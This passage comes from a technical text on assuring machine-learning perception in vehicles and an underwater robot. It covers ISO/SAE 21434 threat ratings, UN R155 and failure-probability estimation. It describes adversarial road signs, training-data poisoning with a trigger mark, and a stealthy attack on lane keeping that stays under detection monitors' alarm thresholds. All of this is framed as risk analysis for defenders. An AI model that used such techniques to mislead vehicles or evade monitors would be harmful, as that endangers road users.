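In the simulator, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a geometric shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its initial speed of 58 km/h. Both scenarios still count as passes because SMIRK is only required to brake.

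The result with the running woman is odd, because a car that braked at 8 m/s² from the start would have slowed to about 12 km/h before reaching her. Borg and colleagues report no delay between the radar's first warning and the braking command, so the car probably lost time before the warning or in the brakes. Testing the detector alone could not have revealed this lost time.

However, four seconds is early for full braking. At 8 m/s², a car travelling at 70 km/h stops in about 24 metres, more than 50 metres short of the pedestrian. Many people would have stepped clear by then. Braking for them is not ghost braking by the team's definition, but it would surprise a driver behind just as much.

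The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations, aiming to cover every pair of conditions, such as each type of pedestrian with each speed. But the published list has no scenario in which the construction worker stands still or in which the car approaches him at more than 54 km/h.

### Lessons and limits

Borg and colleagues found that a simulator is a poor source of non-pedestrian examples. A camera on a real road records signs, animals and litter without anyone planning it, but the simulator includes only what somebody has scripted. The detector learned to tell people from shapes only after the team added cylinders to the training images. How to specify such examples for simulated data remains an open question.

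When given the whole image, the anomaly detector detected nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone on the road, because the background outweighed the object. The developers therefore gave it only the contents of the object detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. It was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. A system for real roads might need one anomaly detector for the surroundings and another for the object.

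SMIRK's results do not carry over to a real car, and RISE forbids anyone to use SMIRK in one. The simulated radar gives all pedestrians one signature and all shapes another, much simpler one. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to apply to real systems but say the parts of the safety case on data and deployment would change the most. They found their industrial partners reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so they largely removed the record of who contributed what. That makes it harder for an outsider to judge how independent the checks were.

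The case's openness is still a considerable strength. Because the team published more than its conclusion, anyone can recalculate the miss rate for the construction worker or compare the written limits with those in the results.

### Later work

In *SMIRK* (2022), Socha, Borg and Henriksson offered the software to other researchers as a system for studying testing and verification. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites both the software and the safety case. Paterson and colleagues, who include the developers of AMLAS, welcome SMIRK as an independent trial of their method, but they still list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

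One attempt to improve the metrics is *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which uses detailed labels of street images to sort detection errors into categories and proposes a new miss rate based on those categories. This could help distinguish a badly drawn box from a missed person.

Paterson and colleagues also describe safety cases from other fields. A wildfire alert system has nearly the same two hazards as SMIRK, since it can miss a real emergency or report a false one. In a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, a new hazard appeared only once the tool was in use, when it diagnosed cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. A correct detection with a badly fitting box is mostly harmless in SMIRK, but a similar error in the cancer tool can mislead a doctor. Engineers therefore have to use each system's hazard analysis to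 set how accurate an outline must be.

In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report on a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles on the track. SMIRK's anomaly detector hands unfamiliar objects over to the driver, but an anomaly detector on a driverless train could not. The train would have to brake for the object or identify it some other way.

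## ISO/SAE 21434: rating attacks on vehicles that use machine learning

SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected the construction worker by accident. An attacker could cause a similar error on purpose by changing what a car's camera captures or the data used to train its detector. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes a procedure for rating attacks called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

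### The steps of a TARA

In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) go through the standard's own example, a headlamp system that an attacker reaches over Bluetooth. The last entry in the table is an added illustration.

| Step | What the team does | Headlamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Lists what has value, and whether its confidentiality, integrity or availability needs protection | The integrity of the message that switches the lamps on and off |
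| Damage scenarios | Describes the harm to road users | The lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree |
| Threat scenarios | Describes what could cause that harm | Someone sends a false "off" message |
| Impact rating | Rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe | Severe for safety |
| Attack paths | Traces the attacker's route | Bluetooth, navigation unit, gateway, lamp switch |
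| Attack feasibility | Rates each path as very low, low, medium or high | Medium |
| Risk value | Looks up a number from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Treatment | Avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk | Reduce it by making the switch reject unsigned messages |

In a second threat scenario, the attacker floods the network so that the automatic high beam stops working. The impact is moderate and operational, the feasibility is low and the risk value is 2. Both values come from the standard's example matrix:

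| Impact | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a risk matrix like those that Cox criticised, but it uses feasibility instead of probability. Feasibility measures how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. A team that retains a risk because of an assumption has to record its reasons.

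### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility but gives three examples. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare them.

The simplest method rates an attack's feasibility only by the access the attacker needs. An attack over a network is rated high, one from nearby (over Bluetooth, for instance) is medium, one that needs local access to the system is low, and one that needs physical access is very low.

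A second method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rank flaws in computer software. It takes only the part of the score that measures how easily someone can exploit a flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the type of access, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for whether a user has to do something. A result of up to 1.05 is rated very low. V is 0.20 for physical access, so even with the highest values for the other three factors, the result is only 0.91. Both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, whether the target is an open test port that exposes a key to the whole fleet or a key inside a well-tested secure chip.

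The third method adds up points for the effort an attack takes. A higher sum means a less feasible attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
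| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A sum of up to 13 is high, 14 to 19 is medium, 20 to 24 is low, and 25 or more is very low. This method can give the open port and the secure chip different ratings, but the result depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. Breier and Hou rated an attack that disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses and got all four ratings for the same unprotected chip, depending on whether somebody had already published the method and whether the attacker owned the car.

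The full CVSS score also measures damage, but as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a false song title and a false braking command both count as losses of integrity. ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this problem by rating impact separately. However, the exploitability part of CVSS still assumes that an attacker gets into a computer, while someone who alters a road sign can mislead a car's camera without touching the car. One analyst might call this physical access, and another might call it nearby access. For a complex attack that needs no privileges and no action by a user, the exploitability score is 0.52 in the first case and 1.62 in the second, so the rating depends on how the analyst interprets the type of access. Neither score reflects the speed of the car or whether the altered sign would still mislead the system in rain.

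### An altered road sign

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a neural network to give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation among the driving tasks at risk. If someone alters a 30 km/h sign near a school so that a learned detector reads it as 80, the damage depends on how the car uses that reading.

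| Impact | The car displays the limit | The car adjusts its speed to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Moderate: a misled driver may have a minor crash | Severe: the car may kill a child |
| Financial | Moderate: a speeding fine | Major: crash damage |
| Operational | Moderate: the display is unreliable | Major: the driver has to switch the function off |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible |

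The moderate safety rating for the display matches *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which predicts that false speed limit notices will confuse drivers and cause light or moderate incidents. For speed control, the difference between the two limits is large, because a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 4 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 31 metres from 80 km/h.

Suppose the attacker needs a month (4 points), expert skills (6) and confidential details of the detector (7), can easily reach the sign (1) and uses ordinary equipment (0). The points add up to 18, which is a medium feasibility rating. If somebody then publishes a method that works on many detectors, the next attacker may need only a week (1), less skill (3) and public knowledge (0). The sum drops to 5, which raises the feasibility rating to high, although nobody has changed the car.

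| Function | Medium feasibility | High feasibility | Rated as "physical access" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Speed control | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Learned components make such a drop likely, because all cars of the same model usually run the same network. Breier and Hou consider an attacker who buys a spare unit and studies it in a laboratory without a time limit. Whatever the attacker learns about the network applies to every car that runs it.

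The team might retain the risk for the display. For speed control, it could avoid the risk by letting the camera lower the car's speed but never raise it, or reduce the risk by requiring a stored map to agree. It should also look for easier attack paths, because Breier and Hou point out that a simple attack can make a sophisticated one irrelevant. Here, an attacker could put up an ordinary sign with the wrong number. A perfect detector would read it correctly, and the car would still speed up. Training the network to resist altered signs would not prevent this attack, but checking the map would protect against both.

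Published experiments give some idea of how hard such attacks are. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) used ISO/SAE 21434 to rate 38 attacks on vehicle cameras and the software that processes their images. Of the four that used stickers or printed images, it rated two as low risk and two as medium. The attackers often needed special equipment or full knowledge of the network. All five high-risk attacks in the car's surroundings used light, such as lasers or projected images, and none required knowledge of the system.

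Kühr and colleagues measured the window of opportunity as the distance between the attacker's equipment and the car. This makes sense for a laser, which somebody has to aim as the car passes. A sticker stays on the sign after the attacker has left, so distance is less relevant than how long the sticker stays up before a road crew notices it. Kühr and colleagues also multiplied the ranks for impact and feasibility, so a severe attack of very low feasibility scores 1 instead of the 2 in the standard's matrix.

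An attack that works in an experiment can still pose little danger in daily life. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California report, argues that attackers may avoid methods that are conspicuous, expensive or awkward to set up. The five factors partly account for expense and awkwardness, but none accounts for the chance that someone will notice the attack.

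### Tampered training data

An attacker can also interfere before the car is built through data poisoning, which means adding, deleting or altering training examples. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an attacker who can change only a limited number of examples and wants the trained model to perform as badly as possible, either in general or on chosen inputs, while the dataset still looks normal enough to pass its checks.

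Suppose the poisoned detector misreads speed limits only when a certain mark is on the sign. The impact ratings are the same as for the altered sign, moderate for the display and severe for speed control. The feasibility depends on where the images come from. These are illustrative points:

| Source of the images | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Display | Speed control |
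|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public dataset that accepts contributions | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 (high) | 3 | 5 |
| The carmaker's recordings; attacker works for the labelling contractor | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 (medium) | 2 | 4 |
| The carmaker's recordings; attacker is an outsider | 17 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 40 (very low) | 1 | 2 |

Every row has the same car, detector and damage, so a team that examines only the vehicle cannot tell which row applies. The team also has to trace the history of its data.

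In *RMF* (2024), Schröder and Breier measured a poisoning attack on a network that classifies German road signs. They tampered with half of the training images, and accuracy fell from 94 to 6 per cent. The attack and the training took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer. This would earn 0 points for time, but the 17 minutes don't include getting access to a carmaker's data, which is the hard part. A developer would also notice a network that is wrong 94 per cent of the time. A poisoned network that fails only on marked signs is more dangerous, because it passes every ordinary test and overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem.

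Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not reduce the attacker's effort to one number, because steps, seconds and computer memory have no common unit. ISO/SAE 21434 imposes a common unit by assigning points. Adding up scores can also introduce mistakes. Schröder and Breier report a total damage score of 4.62, but the score is the sum of four measures that cannot exceed 1 each, and the published values add up to 3.89.

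### Extending the assets and the factors

The standard defines an asset as anything that has value or contributes to value, so training data can qualify. But the headlamp example lists only messages inside the car, and a team that follows it will probably leave out training data. For a learned detector, the asset list should include the training images, their labels, the training software, the network's weights and the test images. Test images are included because an attacker who can alter them can hide the effects of poisoning.

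Pavlitska and colleagues published a TARA of a camera-based perception system alongside their hazard analysis. They name the training pipeline as an asset but set it aside because, they say, the weaknesses of neural networks do not affect it directly. They then list poisoned images as a threat to the network's behaviour and rate the attack's feasibility as high, with the comment "easy injection". They do not specify whose dataset the attacker can reach, although that alone changes the rating from high to very low in the table above.

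Pavlitska and colleagues rate nine threats, five as high, three as medium and one as low. The high ones include a sticker that makes the network see an empty road where there is a vehicle, and an unfamiliar object that someone deliberately places in front of the car. They rate the feasibility of the second attack as medium because such objects are rare. Rarity makes it less likely that a car meets such an object by accident, but an attacker can bring one along. They acknowledge that their ratings rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts.

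The feasibility factors need additions too:

- Reliability: an alteration may work from one angle in sunshine and fail from every other angle.
- Transfer: an attack developed on one network may or may not work on another, which determines how much the attacker has to know.
- Access to data: the window of opportunity should cover the months in which somebody can reach the images, as well as access to the car.
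- Maturity: *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) grades attacks on four levels, from theory with no link to driving up to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice.

The impact scale also omits the number of vehicles affected, so a death is rated severe whether the attack affects one car or every car with the same network. An altered road sign affects the cars that pass it, while poisoned training data can affect a whole fleet, but both get the same rating if they could cause a death.

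Some analysts use other scales. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) averages five scores for damage, ease of repetition, ease of exploitation, number of people affected and ease of discovery. This method does count the people affected. It gives model poisoning 3.8 and a faked sensor 3.0. Averaging lets a low score for discovery offset a high one for damage. At least one of the averages is also wrong. The table gives 2.6 for an attack on the car's modem, but the attack's scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 average 3.2.

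The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) rated 107 risks by impact and likelihood. EU member states carried out the assessment with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its 14 top risks include adversarial attacks on automated driving and a hostile country tampering with such a system during training. Researchers have demonstrated adversarial attacks several times. In one 2020 demonstration, a false road sign shown briefly in a billboard advertisement made a car's driver assistance stop the car in the road. The group knew of no real attack on the AI in a vehicle, but said one would be hard to prove. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, call for more research on attacks during training and on complete systems.

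### Should the rating include detection?

A car may have monitors that raise an alarm when its internal signals look wrong. Neither the impact rating nor the five feasibility factors include the chance that a monitor detects the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) argue that the assessment should account for how often monitors detect an attack in tests and how much the attacker needs to know.

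One study simulated an attack on a lane keeping system. The attacker already has access to the car's internal network and falsifies the car's reported position in the lane. The car steers according to the false position and leaves its lane, while the reported position looks normal. The study compared this attack with cruder ones and with a version that needs confidential design data. Seven monitors checked the signals, five of them trained on normal driving. Each result is the average of three 12-second runs.

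| Attack | Largest distance from the intended path | Highest alarm rate | Risk value | Risk value with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, no design data | 1.25 m | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 1.25 m | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Random values | 25 m | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Replay of old values | 23 m | 79% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Frozen value | 64 m | 66% | 5 | 2.35 |
| No signal | 1.0 m | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

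The two stealthy attacks had almost the same effect. The one that needs design data scores 21 points, which makes its feasibility low, and the other scores 8, which makes it high. This is a useful warning to teams that count on secrecy. The standard's matrix also gives a 5 to four crude attacks that the monitors detect easily. To separate them, ud din and Ahmed modified another formula from the standard:

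Risk = 1 + I × F × (1 − highest alarm rate)

I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, and each is 2 at the top of its scale.

The formula lowers the risk value when a monitor raises an alarm, as if the alarm stopped the attack. In the simulation, random values sent the car 25 metres off its path, yet the risk value falls to 1.01. That is justified only if the car can respond safely to the alarm in time, which the study did not test. The formula also uses the share of signal samples that a monitor flags as the alarm rate. A monitor that flags 66 per cent of a thousand samples a second detects the attack almost at once, so flagging 100 per cent should hardly change the risk. The formula nevertheless gives 2.35 at 66 per cent and 1.00 at 100 per cent.

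Combining samples could also make the stealthy attack easier to detect. A carmaker would have to combine them before alerting anybody, because each monitor flags 1 per cent of normal samples, which means about ten false alarms a second. Over the 9.6 seconds of the attack, a monitor with a 2.4 per cent alarm rate flags about 230 samples, compared with 96 in normal driving. If the alarms are roughly independent, counting them would reveal the difference.

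The impact rating is also questionable. Ud din and Ahmed rate the lane departure as severe, though the simulated vehicle weighs 380 kg and travels at 20 km/h. Becker and colleagues, in their worked example of lane centering, gave a departure below 40 km/h a severity of only S1, which corresponds to a moderate impact. Using that rating here would reduce the highest risk value from 5 to 3.

The underlying argument still holds despite these objections, because two attacks with the same feasibility and impact pose different risks if the car can stop only one of them. But a team should measure detection against an attacker who tries to avoid it. Suppose a map check catches 90 per cent of misread speed limits in ordinary driving. The formula would reduce a risk value of 5 to 1.4, but an attacker could choose a road where the map is out of date and the check might catch nothing.

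### How security and safety ratings meet

A TARA takes its safety impact ratings from the severity scale in ISO 26262, so S3 becomes severe and S0 negligible. It does not rate exposure or controllability. Leaving out exposure is reasonable, because an attacker can wait for a dark, wet evening or pick the sign outside a school.

The lack of a controllability rating is harder to justify. Suppose a detector misreads the speed limit with no attacker involved, and a team rates this S3 and E3. With an attentive driver (C1) the event is ASIL A, and with no driver (C3) it is ASIL C. If an attacker causes the same error with medium feasibility, the risk value is 4 in both cars. The moderate rating for the display in the earlier example also depends on controllability, because a driver could believe the display and kill a child too. The team assumed that most drivers would notice the school, but the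 TARA has no column where a reviewer could check that assumption. The older method in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* rates the driver's ability to limit the harm. A team using ISO/SAE 21434 can write separate damage scenarios for cars with and without an attentive driver, and explain each rating.

No formula converts a risk value into an ASIL, and protection against accidental failures may not help against attacks, or vice versa. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which deliberate faults defeated microcontrollers certified to ASIL D. Those chips run two copies of a calculation and compare the results, which catches random errors but not every error that an attacker designs.

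ISO/SAE 21434 has its own levels, CAL 1 to CAL 4, for how thorough the security work must be. In the standard's example, the level depends on the attack's impact and the type of access it needs. An attack that needs physical access gets at most CAL 2, even if it can kill. In a driverless car, the misread speed limit could therefore require ASIL C development but only CAL 2 security work.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

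ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding where countries apply it. The regulation has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the VCA, the British approval authority. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle from development to its years on the road, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type. Auditors examine the system and interview staff.

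*UN ECE R155 Executive Summary* lists reasons for which an authority must refuse approval, including a risk assessment that omits any of the threats in the regulation's Annex 5 and a failure to protect the vehicle against risks that the manufacturer identified. The authority also tests the protective measures, alone or with the manufacturer, and concentrates on the risks that the assessment rates as high. The choice of feasibility method can therefore affect which risks get tested. If a carmaker treats the altered sign as physical access, speed control gets a risk value of 2, and testers may never look at it.

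The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A road sign is not an electrical or electronic component, but the NIS Cooperation Group interprets Annex 5 as covering manipulated sensor inputs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2024 supplement improved the explanations and examples of spoofing. In 2026, GRVA, the UN working party responsible for the regulation, adopted a further text to clarify the regulation's scope. That text goes to a vote in March 2027.

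Tampering by a supplier is harder to regulate. The NIS Cooperation Group says approval rules are not enough to protect against a supplier whose government forces it to alter a product, because the supplier already has legitimate access and can make the change in a routine update. It recommends that the EU reduce its dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for systems that make driving decisions. It also notes that the EU's AI Act will require vehicle approval rules to take account of data quality and robustness where AI is a safety component.

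## An underwater robot: from a HAZOP to a failure probability

ISO/SAE 21434 rates how easy an attack is because nobody can say how likely one is. Accidental errors raise a similar problem, since a risk matrix needs a likelihood and few teams know how often their learned component fails. Researchers working on an autonomous underwater vehicle used a HAZOP to find out which failures matter, then tried to calculate the probability of one of them.

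The work is part of the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2020 to 2022. The vehicle is a BlueROV2, a small robot with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and a sonar. It follows a route past underwater structures, inspects them and docks in a cage. A YOLOv3 network, from the same family as SMIRK's detector but older, recognises six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the docking cage.

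An underwater robot has nobody on board, so the likely harm is damage to the robot or to a pipeline. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) notes that poor communication under water keeps operators from promptly learning a vehicle's status. A team therefore can't count on anyone to step in as an attentive driver would.

### Three levels of analysis

In an ordinary HAZOP, a team treats the network as one component. The team can record that the network gives the wrong answer, but not what went wrong in training. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) divides the system into three levels and carries out a HAZOP on each.

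| Level | Nodes | Example of a deviation | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | User, hardware, data transmission | No action: the vehicle drifts off course in the current | The camera briefly sends no data | A second guidance system that uses sound |
| Machine learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings, deployment | Wrong label: the network is less accurate | People make mistakes when labelling | Checks on the labels |
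| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection | Wrong extraction: the network loses part of the image | Poor settings in a pooling layer, which shrinks the image | Another type of pooling |

A node is the part that the team examines with the guide words. Inside the model, each layer is a node if the network has five layers or fewer. In a larger network, a node is a block of layers with one function. Qi and colleagues call deviations on the two lower levels "latent hazards", because a wrong label cannot damage a pipeline until a vehicle acts on that label.

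They also adapt the guide words. "Less" and "more" now refer to amounts of data, and "part of" to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The new words are "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label some of the data). "Incapable" is useful under water, where even an expert may be unable to tell a barrel from a rock. "Wrong" is much vaguer than the guide words for lane keeping, which separate a wrong class from a wrong sign.

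### From an unsafe distance to a wrong label

Suppose the vehicle must stay two metres from a pipe but may go closer to a discarded barrel. One hazard is that it comes too close to a pipe. A team could trace this hazard down through the levels:

1. The route planner allows the approach because the detector has reported a barrel.
2. The detector misclassified the pipe because it is inaccurate on pipes covered in weed.
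3. It is inaccurate because the people who prepared the training images labelled short, overgrown sections of pipe as barrels.

The published HAZOP lists several system-level remedies for misclassification. One is to keep the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. That would not help in this example if the network, having been trained on wrong labels, is confident that it sees a barrel. Acoustic guidance could prevent the collision, but the vehicle would still fail to inspect the pipe. The team has to check the labels to correct the cause.

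Qi and colleagues assume that hazards are easier to remedy at higher levels, so they say a team can stop before the lowest level if it has found and mitigated every hazard. This saves work, but a team that stopped after adding acoustic guidance would miss the bad labels.

The method for linking levels is less developed. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words, so "no action" by the vehicle might be related to "no localisation" at a lower level. They acknowledge that this fails when experts choose different words for the same problem. It can also produce too many links, because "wrong" is used for labels, settings and extracted features. The direction of cause is also unclear. They write that a deviation on a higher level may be the main reason for a latent hazard below it, but in the pipe example the cause runs upwards from the label to the vehicle.

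Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects causes and effects with conditional probabilities. The probabilities in their example are only illustrative, and they leave practical use of the network as an open challenge.

### A matrix without a likelihood

Qi and colleagues suggest that a hazard found at several nodes may occur more often and so deserve a higher priority. But the number of nodes where a hazard appears depends on how the team divided the system, and splitting one node in two could double it. To rank hazards by risk, the team needs to know how often they occur.

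In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) explains why that is difficult. Software failures are systematic, and Khlaaf argues that measuring them as if they were random, like hardware failures, is infeasible and does not help uncover the design flaws behind them. Stricter development methods, the usual answer for software, are not enough for a learned component, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore calls the failure probability of AI systems an open problem.

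The paper nevertheless recommends a risk matrix, the hazard risk index from MIL-STD-882E. The index rates severity with a number from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 and frequency with a letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One example gives a rating of 2B to the hazard that a skin cancer classifier's training images don't properly represent all skin tones. Khlaaf describes the index as a product of probability and severity, but the published table only puts the number and the letter side by side, so it doesn't show whether a 1D is more urgent than a 2B. Khlaaf also leaves the method for determining likelihood outside the paper's scope, so a team has to choose the letter some other way.

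Khlaaf says a team must define the system's operating envelope before rating anything. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each use of an AI system, just as aviation authorities approve individual aircraft designs. Every hazard entry should name the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, any protected characteristics and the assets at stake.

An envelope limits the situations a team must consider but does not show how common each one is. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about autonomous vehicles, which need probabilities for the scenarios in their operational design domain as well as a list of them.

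### Adding up the cells

The underwater project had proposed a way to estimate the probability almost two years before Khlaaf's paper. A network may give the same output every time it receives the same image, but the next image depends partly on chance, so systematic errors have a probability of occurring in a given use.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, published the first version of the method. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it to images and applied it to the vehicle. They divide all possible inputs into m small cells and calculate

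λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input comes from cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. Together, the Op values form the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system.

The following example has three large cells and invented numbers. The same network works in a clear fjord and in a muddy estuary.

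| Cell | Error rate | Share of images in the fjord | Share of images in the estuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean object, clear water | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
| Clean object, murky water | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| Overgrown object | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| **Overall error probability** | | **0.37%** | **3.03%** |

For the fjord, the sum is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0037. The network is about eight times as likely to make an error in the estuary, although its error rate in each cell is the same in both places. A risk matrix could easily give both results the same letter. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in ten, which includes both.

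Unlike the exposure rating in ISO 26262, the formula also pairs each situation with its own error rate. Overgrown objects make up 1 per cent of the fjord images but cause 27 per cent of the errors.

The real cells are much smaller. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a puzzle from Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points on a square:

1. They find the smallest distance between recorded points of different classes and make the cells slightly smaller, so that each cell should contain only one class. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
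2. They estimate how often an input will fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the recorded points.
3. They test the network on random points in each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains recorded points of two classes, they assume that the network is always wrong there.
4. They add up the products and calculate an upper bound that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

### From a misclassified object to the hazard

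A wrong answer from the network does not always endanger a pipeline. Dong and colleagues connect the two with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the failures it joins is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them are required.

The team builds the tree from the HAZOP. One entry covers a wrong value passed from object detection to path planning. Its cause is misclassification, and one of its consequences is an unsafe distance. They write out the events between the cause and the consequence, and this chain becomes one branch of the tree.

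Suppose the vehicle comes too close to a pipe if the network misclassifies it and the acoustic guidance fails to correct the course, or if the thruster control fails. For simplicity, assume that a single image decides each approach. If the failures are independent and rare,

P(too close) ≈ P(misclassification) × P(guidance fails) + P(control fails)

If the guidance fails once in 100 approaches and the control once in 100,000, the vehicle comes too close in about 47 of every million approaches in the fjord and 313 in the estuary. A team can also work backwards from the rate the operator tolerates. If that rate is 100 per million, the network may misclassify at most 0.9 per cent of the objects. The network meets this limit in the fjord but not in the estuary, so the team has to improve the vehicle or exclude the estuary from its operating envelope.

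Khlaaf considers fault trees unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for random hardware failures. The objection is partly valid here, because the AND gate assumes that the camera and the acoustic guidance fail independently. If thick weed also makes the guidance fail on one overgrown object in ten, the estuary figure rises from 313 to about 2,100 per million. A fault tree can represent this shared cause, but only if someone has identified it.

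The tolerable figure is also hard to find. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but say a lack of records could prevent this. They urge the industry to start collecting such records.

Another problem is that λ applies to a single input, while the hazard concerns a whole approach. At ten images a second, an error rate of 0.37 per cent means one error every 27 seconds on average. Whether this matters depends on how the planner combines images and whether errors come in clusters, as SMIRK's false detections did. The method assumes that successive inputs are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, write that this is at best approximately true for a car's classifier.

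### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues tried the method on artificial data points, two standard image datasets and several applications. They trained some networks normally and others adversarially, on images altered to mislead them.

| Data and training | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
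| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The operational profile changed the estimate even for the Siemens points. With equal weights for all cells, the estimate was 0.30 per cent. It rose to 0.49 per cent with the real weights because the data are densest near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors.

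The two columns should agree more closely. The method assumes that the data represent actual use, and if the test data do too, the test error also estimates the failure probability. But the new estimate is about 50 times lower than the test error for the digits with ordinary training and almost four times higher for the photographs. Dong and colleagues explain that the digits have a very uneven profile, so a few cells have most of the weight. For the photographs, the method also counts errors on random variations of each image, which an ordinary network handles poorly. A camera may rarely record such variations, so 31.5 per cent is probably a better measure of sensitivity to disturbance than of reliability in use.

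The published upper bounds also need checking. For the Siemens points, the paper reports an estimate of 0.4891 per cent and an upper bound of 0.4899 per cent. With the stated variance of 0.000004, its formula gives a bound of about 0.88 per cent. The published bound matches the formula only if the variance column contains standard deviations.

Dong and colleagues plot the underwater vehicle's failure probability but do not give a number. They report that adversarial training made the network more robust, but its average precision on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For the docking cage it fell from 0.91 to 0.71, a serious loss because the vehicle has to dock itself. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that losing this much accuracy can make a network less reliable overall.

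The best check on the method comes from a medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The tool uses 11 inputs instead of an image, so the team could also estimate its failure probability directly from 100,000 random samples, and the two results agreed. This supports the calculation for a small number of inputs, but the calculation is much harder for images.

### Testing the assumptions

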